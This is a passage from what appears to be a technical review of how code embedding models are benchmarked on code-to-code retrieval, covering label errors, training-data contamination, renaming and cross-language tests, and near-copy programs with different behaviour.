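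Scores also depend on whether a model was trained on the programming language. CodeRankEmbed, which Venuta and colleagues note had no specific training on C++, drops from 80 on Python to 33 on C++. UniXcoder, which also had none, drops from 63 to 22. The 250 problems may differ between languages, so some of the difference could come from the problems, but Qwen3-Embedding and CodeXEmbed score no lower on C++ than on Python. The ranking of the top models also depends on the language. On the JavaScript part of xCodeEval, CodeXEmbed scores 99 and the larger Qwen3-Embedding scores 87.

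### Scores near 100

On C++ CodeNet, three versions in the table score 98, 99 and 100. With 250 queries, a one-point gap is equivalent to failing completely on two or three queries, so a different random sample could remove the gap.

Label errors also matter at this level. One unnoticed pair of identical problems, like the pair in POJ-104, would lower the score of even a model that recognised behaviour perfectly by about 0.4 points, because solutions to the duplicate problem would fill about half of the first 50 places for two of the 250 queries.

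CodeNet in this form still separates weak models from strong ones but can hardly rank the strong ones. Speed is a better basis for choosing between the two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding for work like this. On Venuta and colleagues' hardware, the smaller model processes 74 kilobytes of code per second and the larger one 9. The Java part of xCodeEval remains more informative. The last four models in the table with scores near or above 90 on C++ CodeNet get 98, 93, 79 and 60 on it.

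Same-problem retrieval in general is not saturated. *OASIS* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses Guo and colleagues' data plus six languages that the makers of the embedding model CodeSage added. Queries and candidates are always in the same language, and the score is MAP.

| Model | Python | Java | Ruby | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 30.77 | 16.45 | 32.33 | 21.17 |
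| text-embedding-3-large | 41.51 | 25.75 | 41.70 | 29.25 |
| CodeSage-large | 46.70 | 33.13 | 54.12 | 38.51 |
| OASIS | 66.27 | 37.26 | 58.60 | 47.87 |

CodeSage-large scores 33 on Java here. Its successor, CodeSage-V2, scores 88 or 89 on Java CodeNet in Venuta and colleagues' test, depending on the model's size. Most of the gap probably comes from the change of pool and metric, as it did for UniXcoder, though CodeSage-V2 may well be better too. A tester comparing the leading models of 2026 could start by reusing the 2022 pool, after checking its labels.

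### Where the order reverses

Across all 23 versions, the Java scores on CodeNet and xCodeEval have a rank correlation of 0.98, so the models rank in nearly the same order on both datasets, even though the programs come from different contest sites. Both datasets use the same-problem criterion, however, so a weakness in it would affect both.

Model rankings on the Type 3 part of BigCloneBench tend to run opposite to those on Java CodeNet, with a rank correlation of −0.65. The smaller CodeT5 comes first on Type 3 with 70, while the leading embedding models score between 29 and 42. Even within the CodeT5+ family, the 110-million-parameter version scores higher on Python CodeNet (54 versus 39), but the 220-million-parameter version scores higher on Type 3 (60 versus 38).

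Venuta and colleagues suggest that strong semantic models "over-normalise" code. A model that has learned to ignore wording and layout may have lost the details that identify Type 3 clones.

Faulty labels are another possible explanation. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that many BigCloneBench methods do not perform the task in their label. A model that recognised this and ranked such methods low would score worse than one that matched text. But their audit covered the pairs with the least similar text, which Venuta and colleagues left out for that reason. Type 3 pairs share much of their text, so many are probably similar even where the task label is wrong.

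The test's definition of relevance may explain more than either. A candidate counts as relevant only if the dataset lists it and the query as a Type 3 pair, and the pool contains every method that belongs to at least one such pair. Two methods that both copy a file, but in very different words, can therefore both be in the pool and count as wrong answers for each other. Suppose a query has 96 Type 3 partners, about the average for the BigCloneBench queries, and the pool also holds 200 other methods for the same task. A model that ranked purely by function would mix the two groups and score about 32, which is within the range of the leading embedding models. Those models could score this low without having lost any information about the text, as long as function weighs more heavily in their vectors.

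An exact copy of the query would also count as wrong, because it is a Type 1 clone. This may be one reason even the text-bound models score no higher than 70. Reading CodeXEmbed's first 50 results for a few dozen queries would show which explanation is right. If most of the "wrong" results perform the query's task, the low score reflects well on the model.

### Search in a real repository

Contest archives are unusual in having hundreds of complete programs for one task. In *CORE-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested embedding models on work closer to a coding agent's. The query is a bug report or a request for a change, and the candidates are pieces of one software project as it stood before the change. In one set of tasks, the models must find the code that the developers went on to edit. In another, they must find code and documents that help in understanding the change. For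 comparison, the researchers also tested the models on a selection of traditional code-search tasks, some of them code-to-code.

| Model | Traditional search | Code to edit | Wider context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRankEmbed | 47.4 | 12.1 | 22.5 |
| SweRankEmbed-Large | 45.4 | 22.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6B | 66.9 | 17.0 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8B | 71.7 | 20.3 | 34.4 |

The scores are NDCG@10 in percent. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's fall from 71.7 to 20.3 is hard to interpret by itself, because the queries change from code or short descriptions to long reports, and the pools and numbers of right answers also change. The order of the models is more informative. SweRankEmbed-Large, which was trained to link reports with code, is the weakest of the four on traditional search but the best at finding the code to edit.

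Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B on changes from other GitHub projects. Its score for finding the code to edit rose to 32.8, but its score on traditional search fell to 63.0. So traditional tests measure a skill at least partly separate from the one repository search requires. In a repository, unlike in a contest pool, many of the wrong candidates are closely related to the right one, such as another wrapper around the same function.

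### "Zero-shot" after 2022

UniXcoder's evaluation was fairly clearly zero-shot. Guo and colleagues list its training data as web text and CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from GitHub, and list no contest submissions. It is less certain that OASIS's evaluation was zero-shot. Gao and colleagues trained OASIS on 53 million pairs of GitHub code and descriptions written by a language model, and state that they excluded the test data. But they started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which had already been trained extensively, and its training data may have included contest solutions, since programmers often post them in public repositories.

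A model probably gains a modest advantage from having read some of the test programs during general training, because a program's text doesn't reveal which other programs solve the same problem. Training on pairs of solutions to the same problem helps much more, even if none of those problems appear in the test. On POJ-104, fine-tuning on other problems from the same archive raised CodeBERT's score from 2.55 to 82.67 and UniXcoder's from 29.9 to 90.64. These gains are about as large as the gap between the early models and the leaders of 2026.

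Contest archives are an obvious source of such pairs for training code embedding models. If CodeXEmbed or Qwen3-Embedding was trained on pairs from these archives, the scores of 98 and 99 on CodeNet should be grouped with the fine-tuned results on POJ-104. The models would still be useful, but the scores would no longer be evidence that general training had taught them to recognize what programs do.

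Venuta and colleagues advise researchers to treat undisclosed training data as a threat to validity and to look for suspicious differences between datasets, but they do not test their own 17 models for contamination. Their table is little help in detecting it. Qwen3-Embedding-8B does very well on both contest datasets, as it would whether it understood programs in general or had trained on contest solutions in general.

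There is direct evidence that contest problems leak into the training of other kinds of model. *Beyond Retrieval* reports a test of two code-writing models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on recent contest problems from two periods. The models attempted each problem in its original wording and in a new wording with the same underlying task. Gemini solved fewer problems when they were reworded, in both periods. Claude solved fewer reworded problems from the older period but did about equally well with either wording on the newer one. Some of the models' apparent skill therefore came from recognising the problems.

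The same paper criticises CoIR, a popular collection of ten datasets for code search. More than 85% of CoIR's material comes from CodeSearchNet and datasets derived from it, which several well-known code models were trained on. One CoIR task cuts functions in two at a random point and treats the two pieces as a matching pair, so a high score on it is no evidence that a model can match programs that solve the same problem in different ways.

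*Beyond Retrieval* uses reworded problems and newly generated solutions to limit contamination. On its code-to-code task, which always crosses languages, Qwen3-Embedding-8B has an NDCG@10 of 0.320, compared with 0.384 for the smallest Qwen3-Embedding and 0.698 for Google's Gemini Embedding 2. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has near-perfect scores on CodeNet, and contamination of the older tests could be part of the reason for the difference. But the pool in *Beyond Retrieval* also contains failed solutions to the query's own problem, and either these or the change of language could have lowered the model's score. A cleaner check for contamination would keep Venuta and colleagues' design and compare a model's scores on problems published before and after the model's release.

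## Experiments that change comments, names and programming language

A model can score well on same-problem retrieval by matching features that solutions happen to share, such as an input format or names taken from the problem statement. Some experiments measure how well such a feature alone identifies the problem, and others change the feature without changing what the program does.

### Operators, keywords and shared words

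Puri and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify which problem a CodeNet program solves. Its only input was the relative frequency of certain operators and keywords in the program, with 56 kinds of token for C++, 71 for Python and 81 for Java. This input left out names, comments, literal values and the order of the tokens. A second network received the same tokens in their original order.

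| Set | Chance of a correct guess | Frequencies only | Same tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 0.4% | 71.0% | 89.5% |
| Python800 | 0.13% | 67.8% | 87.5% |
| C++1000 | 0.1% | 68.3% | 94.0% |
| C++1400 | 0.07% | 64.5% | 93.7% |

Training the frequency network on C++1400 took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. The network picks the right problem out of 1,400 nearly two times in three, but it cannot detect many errors in the code. For instance, it cannot distinguish the Python card program from the faulty copy with `range(1,N)`, because the two differ only in a number.

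Unlike a zero-shot model, the network had trained on nearly 200 labelled solutions to each problem in three of the four sets, and on more in C++1000, so it could learn which frequencies separate those problems. The result shows that the cue exists, but not that embedding models use it. Puri and colleagues also tested AROMA, a method that extracts features from parse trees by fixed rules, without training. Its MAP@R was between 0.15 and 0.19, far above that of a random ordering (below 0.001) but well below the 0.64 to 0.78 of a network trained on other problems.

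Running a keyword search on the retrieval task is a more direct check. BM25 ranks candidates by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. *UniCoR* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) included BM25 in a code-to-code test on four sets of Java and Python programs, with searches both within and between the two languages. BM25 had an average MAP of 39.7. Three early neural models, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, had 10.4, 29.2 and 46.7, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had 58.5. Since BM25 only matches words, a MAP of 40 on data like this is not evidence that a model represents what the code does.

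### Rewriting the query and the pool

Venuta and colleagues tested embedding models on rewritten Java and Python programs from their CodeNet data. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, rewrite the programs in a cleaner style with explanatory comments, then made three more versions from the result.

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| LLM | Cleaner style, with explanatory comments |
| R1 | LLM version without any comments |
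| R2 | LLM version with names replaced by `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of appearance |
| R3 | LLM version with both changes |

They paired each version of the queries with each version of the pool, including the originals, and measured P@50. When both the queries and the pool were the LLM version, Code Llama's P@50 rose from 20 to 48 on Java and from 44 to 73 on Python. The P@50 of CodeXEmbed, a much stronger model, rose from 87 to 92 on Java, while that of Nomic Embed Code fell by two points on Python. Rewriting only the Java queries made almost no difference.

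Venuta and colleagues conclude that a consistent style makes retrieval easier, but the new comments may also have added information about what each program does. To write a useful comment, Qwen, the rewriting model, has to identify the program's purpose. If it describes many card-game solutions as "sort the cards and deal them out alternately", Code Llama can match the solutions by their English comments. Part of the gain would then reflect Qwen's ability to interpret code rather than Code Llama's.

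Style must account for some of it, though. Code Llama scored higher on Java with R3 than with the original programs, even though R3 has no comments or meaningful names. The variety in the contestants' own names and layout seems to have hurt this model's retrieval more than it helped.

Venuta and colleagues' Java results contradict their claim that the best models are robust to changes in style, comments and names. CodeXEmbed's score fell from an initial 87 to 72 under R1, which is the LLM version without its comments. The model scored 92 on the LLM version with comments, so removing them lowered the score by about 20 points. The claim holds up better in Python, where comments mattered less to the strongest models.

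The fall from 87 to 72 is harder to explain than the fall from 92. Venuta and colleagues attribute it to the loss of comments, but Puri and colleagues warn that CodeNet programs may have few comments. If so, the rewriting removed something else that CodeXEmbed had been using, such as the names contestants chose, or it introduced mistakes. Venuta and colleagues do not report running the rewritten programs to check that they still worked.

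They take the baseline of 87 from their main comparison, but that comparison lists 91 and 94 for the two sizes of CodeXEmbed. This discrepancy is about as large as the five-point gain from rewriting, so that gain is weak evidence. The 15-point fall and Code Llama's gains of 28 and 29 points are too large to dismiss for this reason.

Venuta and colleagues cite *SACL* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a study of textual bias in code retrieval, for the broader point that search models rely on text more than on meaning. They also draw on it to explain that R3 gave the worst results overall because removing every textual cue at once breaks the associations that models learned in training between names, documentation and purpose.

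### Hiding names from searches in English

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARC*, replaced names in C and C++ functions from GitHub projects. The test set has 1,245 pairs of an English description and a function. A language model wrote the descriptions and was told not to mention names from the code. Because the descriptions are the queries, this is not a code-to-code test, but the candidates are code and several of the models also appear in code-to-code comparisons.

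Each function comes in a version with neutral names, such as `func_a` and `var_b`, and a version with random names. Wang and colleagues also separated functions that need only the standard library from functions that use data types defined elsewhere in the same project. The scores are NDCG in percent.

| Model | Standard library only: original | Neutral | Random | Custom types: original | Neutral | Random |
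|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 64.5 | 46.4 | 35.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 14.4 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 83.6 | 74.8 | 66.6 | 85.9 | 44.2 | 32.5 |
| Nomic Embed Code | 88.6 | 87.5 | 77.1 | 93.6 | 73.4 | 55.3 |
| OASIS | 89.1 | 87.1 | 82.3 | 91.1 | 74.8 | 67.2 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 83.9 | 94.1 | 81.1 | 75.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that current models depend heavily on names "rather than the underlying code semantics". This fits CodeT5+, which loses almost half its score on the simpler functions when their names are random, much better than it fits Voyage-code-3. Voyage-code-3 loses 1.4 points with neutral names and about five with random ones, so it must rely mostly on the rest of the code.

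The losses are much larger for functions with custom types, but there the names hold information that the rest of the function may not. Suppose a function returns `account.balance * account.rate`. A search for "compute the interest on an account" should find it. After renaming, the function returns `var_a.var_b * var_a.var_c`, which is the same product but could equally be the area of a rectangle or the price of an order. A model that ranks the renamed function lower has not necessarily ignored what the function does.

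Functions that call other functions from the same project raise the same difficulty, because a call to `func_a` is uninformative without the code of `func_a`. Wang and colleagues tested these functions alone and with the code of their helpers attached. With random names, Voyage-code-3 scored 30.5 without the helpers and 66.4 with them. Part of this gain has another cause, since the two forms count relevant results differently and the model also scored higher with helpers when the names were intact (89.1 against 66.7). Still, renaming lowered its score by 36 points without the helpers and by only 23 with them. OpenAI's model lost slightly more with the helpers than without them, so the extra code did not help every model make up for the missing names.

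Compiling the functions into assembly, the low-level language closest to what the processor runs, removes the names and changes the rest of the text. On the standard-library functions, Voyage-code-3 scored 34.1 when the candidates were in assembly, and OpenAI's model scored 11.5. The assembly behaves the same as the C++ code, so compiling would not affect a representation of behaviour alone. But the assembly version is also about six times as long, and these models may have seen little assembly in training.

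Training can recover part of the loss. Wang and colleagues trained CodeT5+ further on functions from other projects that had been given random names. Its MRR on standard-library functions with random names rose from 29.5 to 60.9. The renamed functions therefore contained usable information that the original CodeT5+ had not captured. The same training lowered OASIS's scores, and a gap between original and renamed code remained for both models.

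### Reading a fall after renaming

Contest programs avoid one of CLARC's difficulties. A complete program that reads input and prints an answer contains everything needed to tell what it does, whatever its variables are called. If a model scores lower on renamed contest programs, the drop cannot be because the renaming removed information needed to tell what they do.

The fall still has more than one possible cause. Few programmers name their variables `v1` to `v20`, so little such code appears in a model's training data, and the model may represent it poorly. Renaming in order of appearance also gives unrelated programs the same vocabulary. Two programs with ten variables each might share no names before renaming and all ten afterwards. This brings wrong candidates closer to the query, which can change the ranking even if the model represents the rest of each program as before.

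A P@50 of 72 is low compared with 92, but a random ordering of that pool would score 0.4. The rewritten programs without comments therefore still contained plenty of information that the model could use, which could be about their function or about other surface features. Puri and colleagues' frequency network takes no names or comments as input, so renaming every variable would leave its output unchanged. Passing a test of robustness to renaming is therefore poor evidence that a model represents behaviour, although failing one can reveal reliance on names.

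### Removing shortcuts from training

Surface features can also affect what a model learns. *Addressing Leakage in Self-Supervised Contextualized Code Retrieval* (Villmow, Campos and colleagues, 2022) studied a search tool for filling gaps in unfinished programs. The query is a program with a passage missing, and the tool searches other programs for passages that would do what the missing one should. Queries and candidates are both code, but a correct result complements the query instead of doing the same thing.

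To get training examples without labels, Villmow and colleagues cut passages out of existing files and trained a model to match each passage to the file it came from. The model could succeed without learning anything about what the code does, because the passage and the rest of the file share variable names and a level of indentation, and sometimes each contains one half of a pair of brackets. To remove these clues, the researchers cut along the boundaries of the syntax tree, hid most of the shared names in one piece or the other, and usually shifted the passage to the left margin.

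They tested the results on COCOS, a set of 606 queries for 31 tasks that they built by hand from BigCloneBench methods. They added 10,000 unrelated passages to the retrieval pool. None of the models had trained on COCOS.

| Training examples | MAP | P@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random cuts | 15.65 | 45.87 |
| Cuts along the syntax tree | 26.47 | 58.09 |
| Syntax-tree cuts, shared names hidden | 33.78 | 69.80 |
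| Syntax-tree cuts, indentation removed | 36.32 | 59.41 |
| All three changes | 50.87 | 73.60 |

The model trained on random cuts often ranked a correct answer first but missed most of the others. Villmow and colleagues found that it retrieved only passages with similar names. BM25 reached a MAP of 27.95, higher than this model's, once it split names such as `readLine` into separate words.

About 11 of the 35 points gained came from cutting along the syntax tree. After that step, hiding names added 7 points and removing indentation added 10, but doing both added 24. Names or indentation alone were probably enough to solve much of the training task, so a model without one could use the other. The test programs stayed the same throughout, so this is stronger evidence about learning than a renaming test can give. It shows that shortcuts in the training data had kept the model from learning something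 more useful, but not that models trained in other ways have the same weakness.

### The programming language as a surface feature

A Ruby program and a Java program can do the same thing with hardly a line in common. Cross-language search is therefore a natural test of whether vectors reflect more than text, and Guo and colleagues included it in the original benchmark. The table gives MAP for each pair of languages, first for UniXcoder and then for CodeBERT.

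| Query | Ruby candidates | Python candidates | Java candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 29.05 / 13.55 | 26.36 / 3.18 | 15.16 / 0.71 |
| Python | 23.96 / 3.12 | 30.15 / 14.39 | 15.07 / 0.96 |
| Java | 13.61 / 0.55 | 14.53 / 0.42 | 16.12 / 7.62 |

Scores within a column use the same candidate pool. When the candidates are in Java, CodeBERT drops from 7.62 with Java queries to 0.96 with Python queries, while UniXcoder drops only from 16.12 to 15.07. Most of what CodeBERT finds within one language must depend on features that don't carry over to another language.

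Much of UniXcoder's advantage comes from training on English comments. When Guo and colleagues trained it without comments, its score for Ruby queries and Java candidates fell by about half, from 15.16 to 7.50, while its score for Java queries and Java candidates fell only from 16.12 to 13.20. Comments describe Ruby and Java functions in the same words, so they help the model relate code in the two languages.

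### When the pool mixes languages

In Guo and colleagues' test, every candidate in a given search is in the same language, so a preference for the query's own language can't affect the ranking. Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023), in *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, also tested pools that mix languages. They used XLCoST, a dataset of programs translated into up to seven languages, and searched for translations of the query in three kinds of pool. The first contained a single target language, the second contained several languages but not the query's own, and the third included the query's language too, so a preference for it could affect the ranking. The scores are MRR in percent.

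| Model | One target language | Several, without the query's | Several, with the query's | Same pool as the previous column, language component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 51.2 | 38.2 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 83.1 | 60.5 | 8.2 | 21.4 |
| StarEncoder | 79.9 | 47.6 | 19.8 | 26.7 |
| CodeT5+ | 89.5 | 49.0 | 29.9 | 41.7 |
| UniXcoder | 97.6 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 83.4 |

GraphCodeBERT appears good at cross-language retrieval in the first column and very poor at it in the third. Its score falls from 60.5 to 8.2 when programs in the query's own language are added to the pool. The mixed pools are presumably larger, which would lower the scores somewhat, but size can hardly explain so large a fall. Programs in the query's language must be ranking at the top, and they are all wrong answers because XLCoST has only one solution per problem in each language.

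A small example shows how a model can do well in one pool and badly in the other. Suppose that each vector has two numbers, one for the language and one for the task. A Python program that sorts a list has the vector (3, 1), and a Python program for another task has (3, −1). The corresponding Java programs have (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). If the Python sorting program is the query, its cosines are:

| Candidate | Cosine with the query | After removing the language part |
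|---|---|---|
| Python, other task | 0.8 | −1 |
| Java, sorting | −0.8 | 1 |
| Java, other task | −1 | −1 |

The sorting program ranks first in a Java-only pool even though its cosine is negative, but in a mixed pool the unrelated Python program scores much higher. The vectors encode the task in both cases, but the programming language has a larger effect on the cosine.

Utpala and colleagues assume that real vectors have the same structure, with a language component $e^s$ and a component $e^a$ that doesn't depend on the language:

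$$e = e^s + e^a$$

The simplest way to remove the language component is centering, which means averaging the vectors of many programs in one language and subtracting that average from each of them. In the example, this subtracts (3, 0) from the Python vectors and (−3, 0) from the Java vectors, which gives the last column of the table. With real programs, the average can contain more than the language component. If most of the sampled PHP programs build web pages, the PHP average also reflects that task, and subtracting it removes some of the meaning. Centering lowered StarEncoder's score in the pool with all languages from 19.8 to 14.0.

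Another method usually worked better. It compares the averages of all the languages, finds the directions in which they differ, and removes only the part of each vector that lies along those directions:

$$e^a = e - M_s M_s^{\top} e$$

The columns of $M_s$ are unit vectors along the directions the method removes. The method needs no translated programs, and 100 samples per language were enough for most of the gain. The last column of the model table shows the scores obtained with this method.

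Utpala and colleagues report gains of up to 17 points of MRR, and their detailed results include larger ones. When they used the special token's state from CodeBERT instead of the average, its score in single-language pools rose from 47.2 to 73.5. Subtraction cannot add knowledge about programs to a vector, so the vector already contained the information that produced these gains. A poor retrieval score can therefore mean that a model represents the task but gives it too little weight.

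Utpala and colleagues call the part that remains semantic, but it does not necessarily reflect function. Translations often keep the original's variable names and order of steps, and a model could match those in any language. UniXcoder gained less than a point in every kind of pool, which Utpala and colleagues attribute to its training to align languages.

### Training for cross-language search

Translations are much easier to find than independent solutions. In *ZC3*, Li, Liu and colleagues tested UniXcoder with Python queries and Java candidates on three datasets. Its MAP was 84.3 on the translations in XLCoST, but only 28.8 on contest solutions from AtCoder and 24.4 on solutions from Google Code Jam. Its high score on XLCoST is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do in a contest archive.

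ZC3 is CodeBERT with additional training. Li and colleagues call it zero-shot because its training includes no pairs of equivalent programs in different languages. The training does include pairs in the same language, taken from the first 3,500 problems in Guo and colleagues' dataset. Further training steps make the vectors for different languages more alike. One of these steps adds a classifier that predicts a program's language from its vector, and trains the model to make the classifier fail.

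The table gives MAP averaged over language pairs for the 500 held-out problems, and MAP for Python queries and Java candidates on the other two sets.

| Model | Held-out problems | AtCoder | Code Jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1.14 | 3.81 | 8.33 |
| UniXcoder | 13.37 | 28.81 | 24.42 |
| CodeBERT trained on same-language pairs | 58.62 | 89.36 | 63.45 |
| ZC3 | 66.38 | 92.25 | 73.92 |

Same-language training accounted for 57 of the 65 points that ZC3 gained over CodeBERT on the held-out problems, and the language-alignment steps added the other eight. Training a model to match solutions within one language apparently teaches it most of what it needs to match them across languages. The effect extended to languages outside this training. On XLCoST, with Python queries and C candidates, the score rose from 1.79 to 94.49.

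The AtCoder scores may be too high, so the scores on the held-out problems are more reliable. Li and colleagues attribute their training data to CodeSearchNet, but the data's program counts exactly match those of Guo and colleagues' dataset, which comes from CodeNet. Puri and colleagues collected CodeNet from AtCoder and one other site. Some AtCoder test problems could therefore be among the 3,500 training problems, which would help explain why the model does so much better on AtCoder than on Code Jam.

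Yang and colleagues started from UniXcoder and trained UniCoR on the same 3,500 problems, using English descriptions and equivalent programs in different languages. They also penalized any difference between the overall distributions of two languages' vectors. In the code-to-code test, UniCoR reached a MAP of 78.8, compared with 69.0 for ZC3, 46.7 for UniXcoder and 39.7 for BM25. Yang and colleagues removed overlaps between their training and test data, but they had still trained UniCoR extensively on the same-problem criterion, so its score is not zero-shot in the sense that Guo and colleagues intended.

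Yang and colleagues also compared searches within and across languages, averaging over the existing models. With Java queries, switching the candidates from Python to Java raised MRR from 41.1 to 46.6 but lowered MAP from 30.0 to 21.1. They infer that a shared language makes one right answer easy to find by its wording, while solutions written differently still rank low. That would be an important sign that the models rely on text, and it resembles what Villmow and colleagues saw in their model trained on random cuts.

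The mix of datasets may be a simpler explanation for the averages, though. XLCoST, one of the four datasets, has only one solution per problem in each language, so a Java query has no correct answers among the other Java programs. The dataset can therefore raise the cross-language average without properly contributing to the same-language one. Each cross-language search in XLCoST also has only one correct answer, so average precision equals reciprocal rank, which brings the two scores closer together. Reporting each dataset separately, with the same queries for both target languages, would show whether the pattern comes from the models or from the mix of datasets.

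## Experiments that add near-copies with different behaviour

In Sun and colleagues' cross-language test on Codeforces problems, the embedding model CodeR ranked a right answer in the top ten for 99.6% of queries. Each query had two right answers, and the other 7,422 programs in the pool solved other problems. A model could therefore reach 100% by recognising which problem a program belongs to, even if it could not tell a working solution from a broken one.

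Testing whether a model recognises more than the topic requires adding wrong candidates that closely resemble right ones, such as the faulty card program with `range(1,N)`. Some researchers have had language models write such programs, and others have taken failed attempts from contest archives.

### Variants written by language models

In their 2025 study of functional consistency, Li and colleagues took one program for each POJ-104 problem and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write four kinds of variant. The language model first identified the program's purpose and wrote test cases shared by all the variants for that problem. Copies with superficial changes (new names, comments or dead code) and complete reimplementations had to pass these tests. The other two kinds were entirely different programs and near-copies that kept the original's structure but did something else. Both had to run without crashing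 and produce different outputs.

Li and colleagues then used CodeBLEU to discard variants whose similarity to the original was too high or too low for their category. Two reviewers checked 20 of every 100 remaining variants. This produced the POJ-Evl dataset. The same procedure on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, produced HumanEval-Evl.

| Variant | POJ-Evl, training | POJ-Evl, test | HumanEval-Evl, training | HumanEval-Evl, test |
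|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superficially changed copy | 1,546 | 538 | 817 | 120 |
| Reimplementation | 1,518 | 533 | 632 | 110 |
| Different program | 1,513 | 548 | 831 | 120 |
| Behaviour-changing near-copy | 1,626 | 813 | 654 | 120 |

The labels for the last two rows are more reliable, because one different output is enough to prove that two programs differ, whereas programs that pass the same few tests may still differ on other inputs. These near-copies also change more of the original than a one-character edit does. The prompt specified "absolutely different core functionality" in a similar structure, and the printed example has a CodeBLEU of only 0.45, so they should be easier to tell from the original than the faulty card program is.

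To test a model, Li and colleagues computed the cosine between the embeddings of each variant and its original. They counted the pair as equivalent if the cosine was above a fixed threshold. For BGE-M3 the threshold was 0.6, which had worked best on BigCloneBench.

| Variant | BGE-M3 | BGE-M3 trained on POJ-104 | BGE-M3 trained on POJ-Evl | bge-en-icl | bge-en-icl trained on POJ-Evl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
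| Superficially changed copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reimplementation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different program | 0.038 | 0.296 | 0.845 | 0.170 | 0.693 |
| Behaviour-changing near-copy | 0.003 | 0.149 | 0.743 | 0.029 | 0.560 |

Li and colleagues call these F1 scores, but they seem to be the share of pairs that the model classified correctly. If so, the untrained BGE-M3 rejected 2 of the 813 near-copies, and its overall average works out to exactly the figure they report.

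Without any tuning, bge-en-icl has a MAP@R of 90.76 on POJ-104 retrieval, but it scores 0.03 on near-copies made from POJ-104 programs.

### A threshold is not a ranking

Ranking quality and accuracy at a fixed threshold are different measures. Suppose a model gives a reimplementation a cosine of 0.9 with the original, a near-copy 0.8 and an unrelated program 0.7. The ranking is perfect, but at a threshold of 0.6 the model accepts all three and scores 0 on both kinds of wrong program. At the same threshold, a model that gives the reimplementation 0.50 and the near-copy 0.55 gets a perfect score for rejecting the near-copy, even though it ranks the two in the wrong order.

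The results for different programs suggest that much of bge-en-icl's failure comes from the threshold. The model accepts 83% of these programs as equivalent on POJ-Evl, although its MAP@R shows that it ranks solutions to other POJ-104 problems low. On HumanEval-Evl it scores 0.41 on different programs and 0.39 on near-copies, so near-copies are barely harder for it than programs that look nothing like the original. Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the trained model did better at every threshold. This makes the gain from training more credible, but it still doesn't show whether a reimplementation ranks above a near-copy for the same query.

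BGE-M3's results after training are more informative. The version trained on POJ-Evl still accepts every reimplementation at a threshold of 0.6 but rejects about 604 of the 813 near-copies, so a search would also rank most near-copies below the reimplementations. Training on POJ-104 itself raised the score only from 0.003 to 0.149. One would expect this from same-problem labels, since the negative examples in such training are solutions to other problems.

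It is less clear how far the improvement extends, because the same language models, following the same prompts, wrote both the training and test variants. Li and colleagues also do not report keeping the training problems separate from the test problems. BGE-M3 may have partly learned how GPT-4 tends to alter a program when asked to change what it does.

In Li and colleagues' one retrieval test on another dataset, fine-tuning bge-en-icl on xCodeEval gave a top-50 accuracy of 42.25, and adding POJ-Evl raised it to 43.36. They report that the difference is statistically significant over five runs, but it is about the size of the variation between runs. The metric also suits the purpose poorly, because a query counts as a success even if 49 faulty programs rank above the first correct one. A more direct experiment would put the near-copies into the retrieval pool and count how often a reimplementation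 outranks them. Li and colleagues already have the programs for this.

### One edit away from correct

*EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) adds faulty copies of correct functions to the pool. The benchmark has 939 Python tasks, on subjects from dates to geometry. For each task, GPT-5.4 wrote a correct function, up to ten tests (usually at least seven) and up to four faulty copies. Each copy has one targeted change, such as `<=` instead of `<`, two swapped arguments or a missing check for a special case. The median change affects a single character.

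Kapoor and Khan tested all the functions. The correct ones passed all their tests, and each of the 3,755 faulty copies failed at least one. This check is necessary because an earlier model that they asked for faulty functions wrote correct ones in 127 of 400 cases.

The queries are English descriptions of the functions, and the pool contains all 4,694 functions. If $\mathrm{pass}(i)$ is 1 when the function at rank $i$ passes all the query's tests and 0 otherwise, the two main scores are

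$$exec@k = \max_{i \le k}\, \mathrm{pass}(i), \qquad execp@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{pass}(i)$$

Exec@$k$ is top-$k$ accuracy and execution precision is P@$k$, both computed from test results instead of same-problem labels. Each query has only one correct function in the pool, so execution precision equals exec@$k$ divided by $k$. Its maximum at $k = 10$ is 0.1, which the best models reach.

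Kapoor and Khan also removed some or all of each query's faulty copies to see how much difference they made.

| Model | exec@1, no faulty copies | exec@1, one faulty copy | exec@1, all faulty copies | exec@3, all | exec@10, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.993 | 0.678 | 0.331 | 0.823 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 0.984 | 0.718 | 0.329 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Embed | 0.928 | 0.615 | 0.224 | 0.795 | 0.984 |
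| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.976 | 0.613 | 0.214 | 0.784 | 0.997 |

The column without faulty copies resembles an ordinary retrieval test, and the leading models get nearly perfect scores on it. With one faulty copy, a model that always narrowed the choice to the correct function and its faulty copy, then picked between them at random, would score 0.5. The leading models score higher, so their vectors contain a little information about which function is correct.

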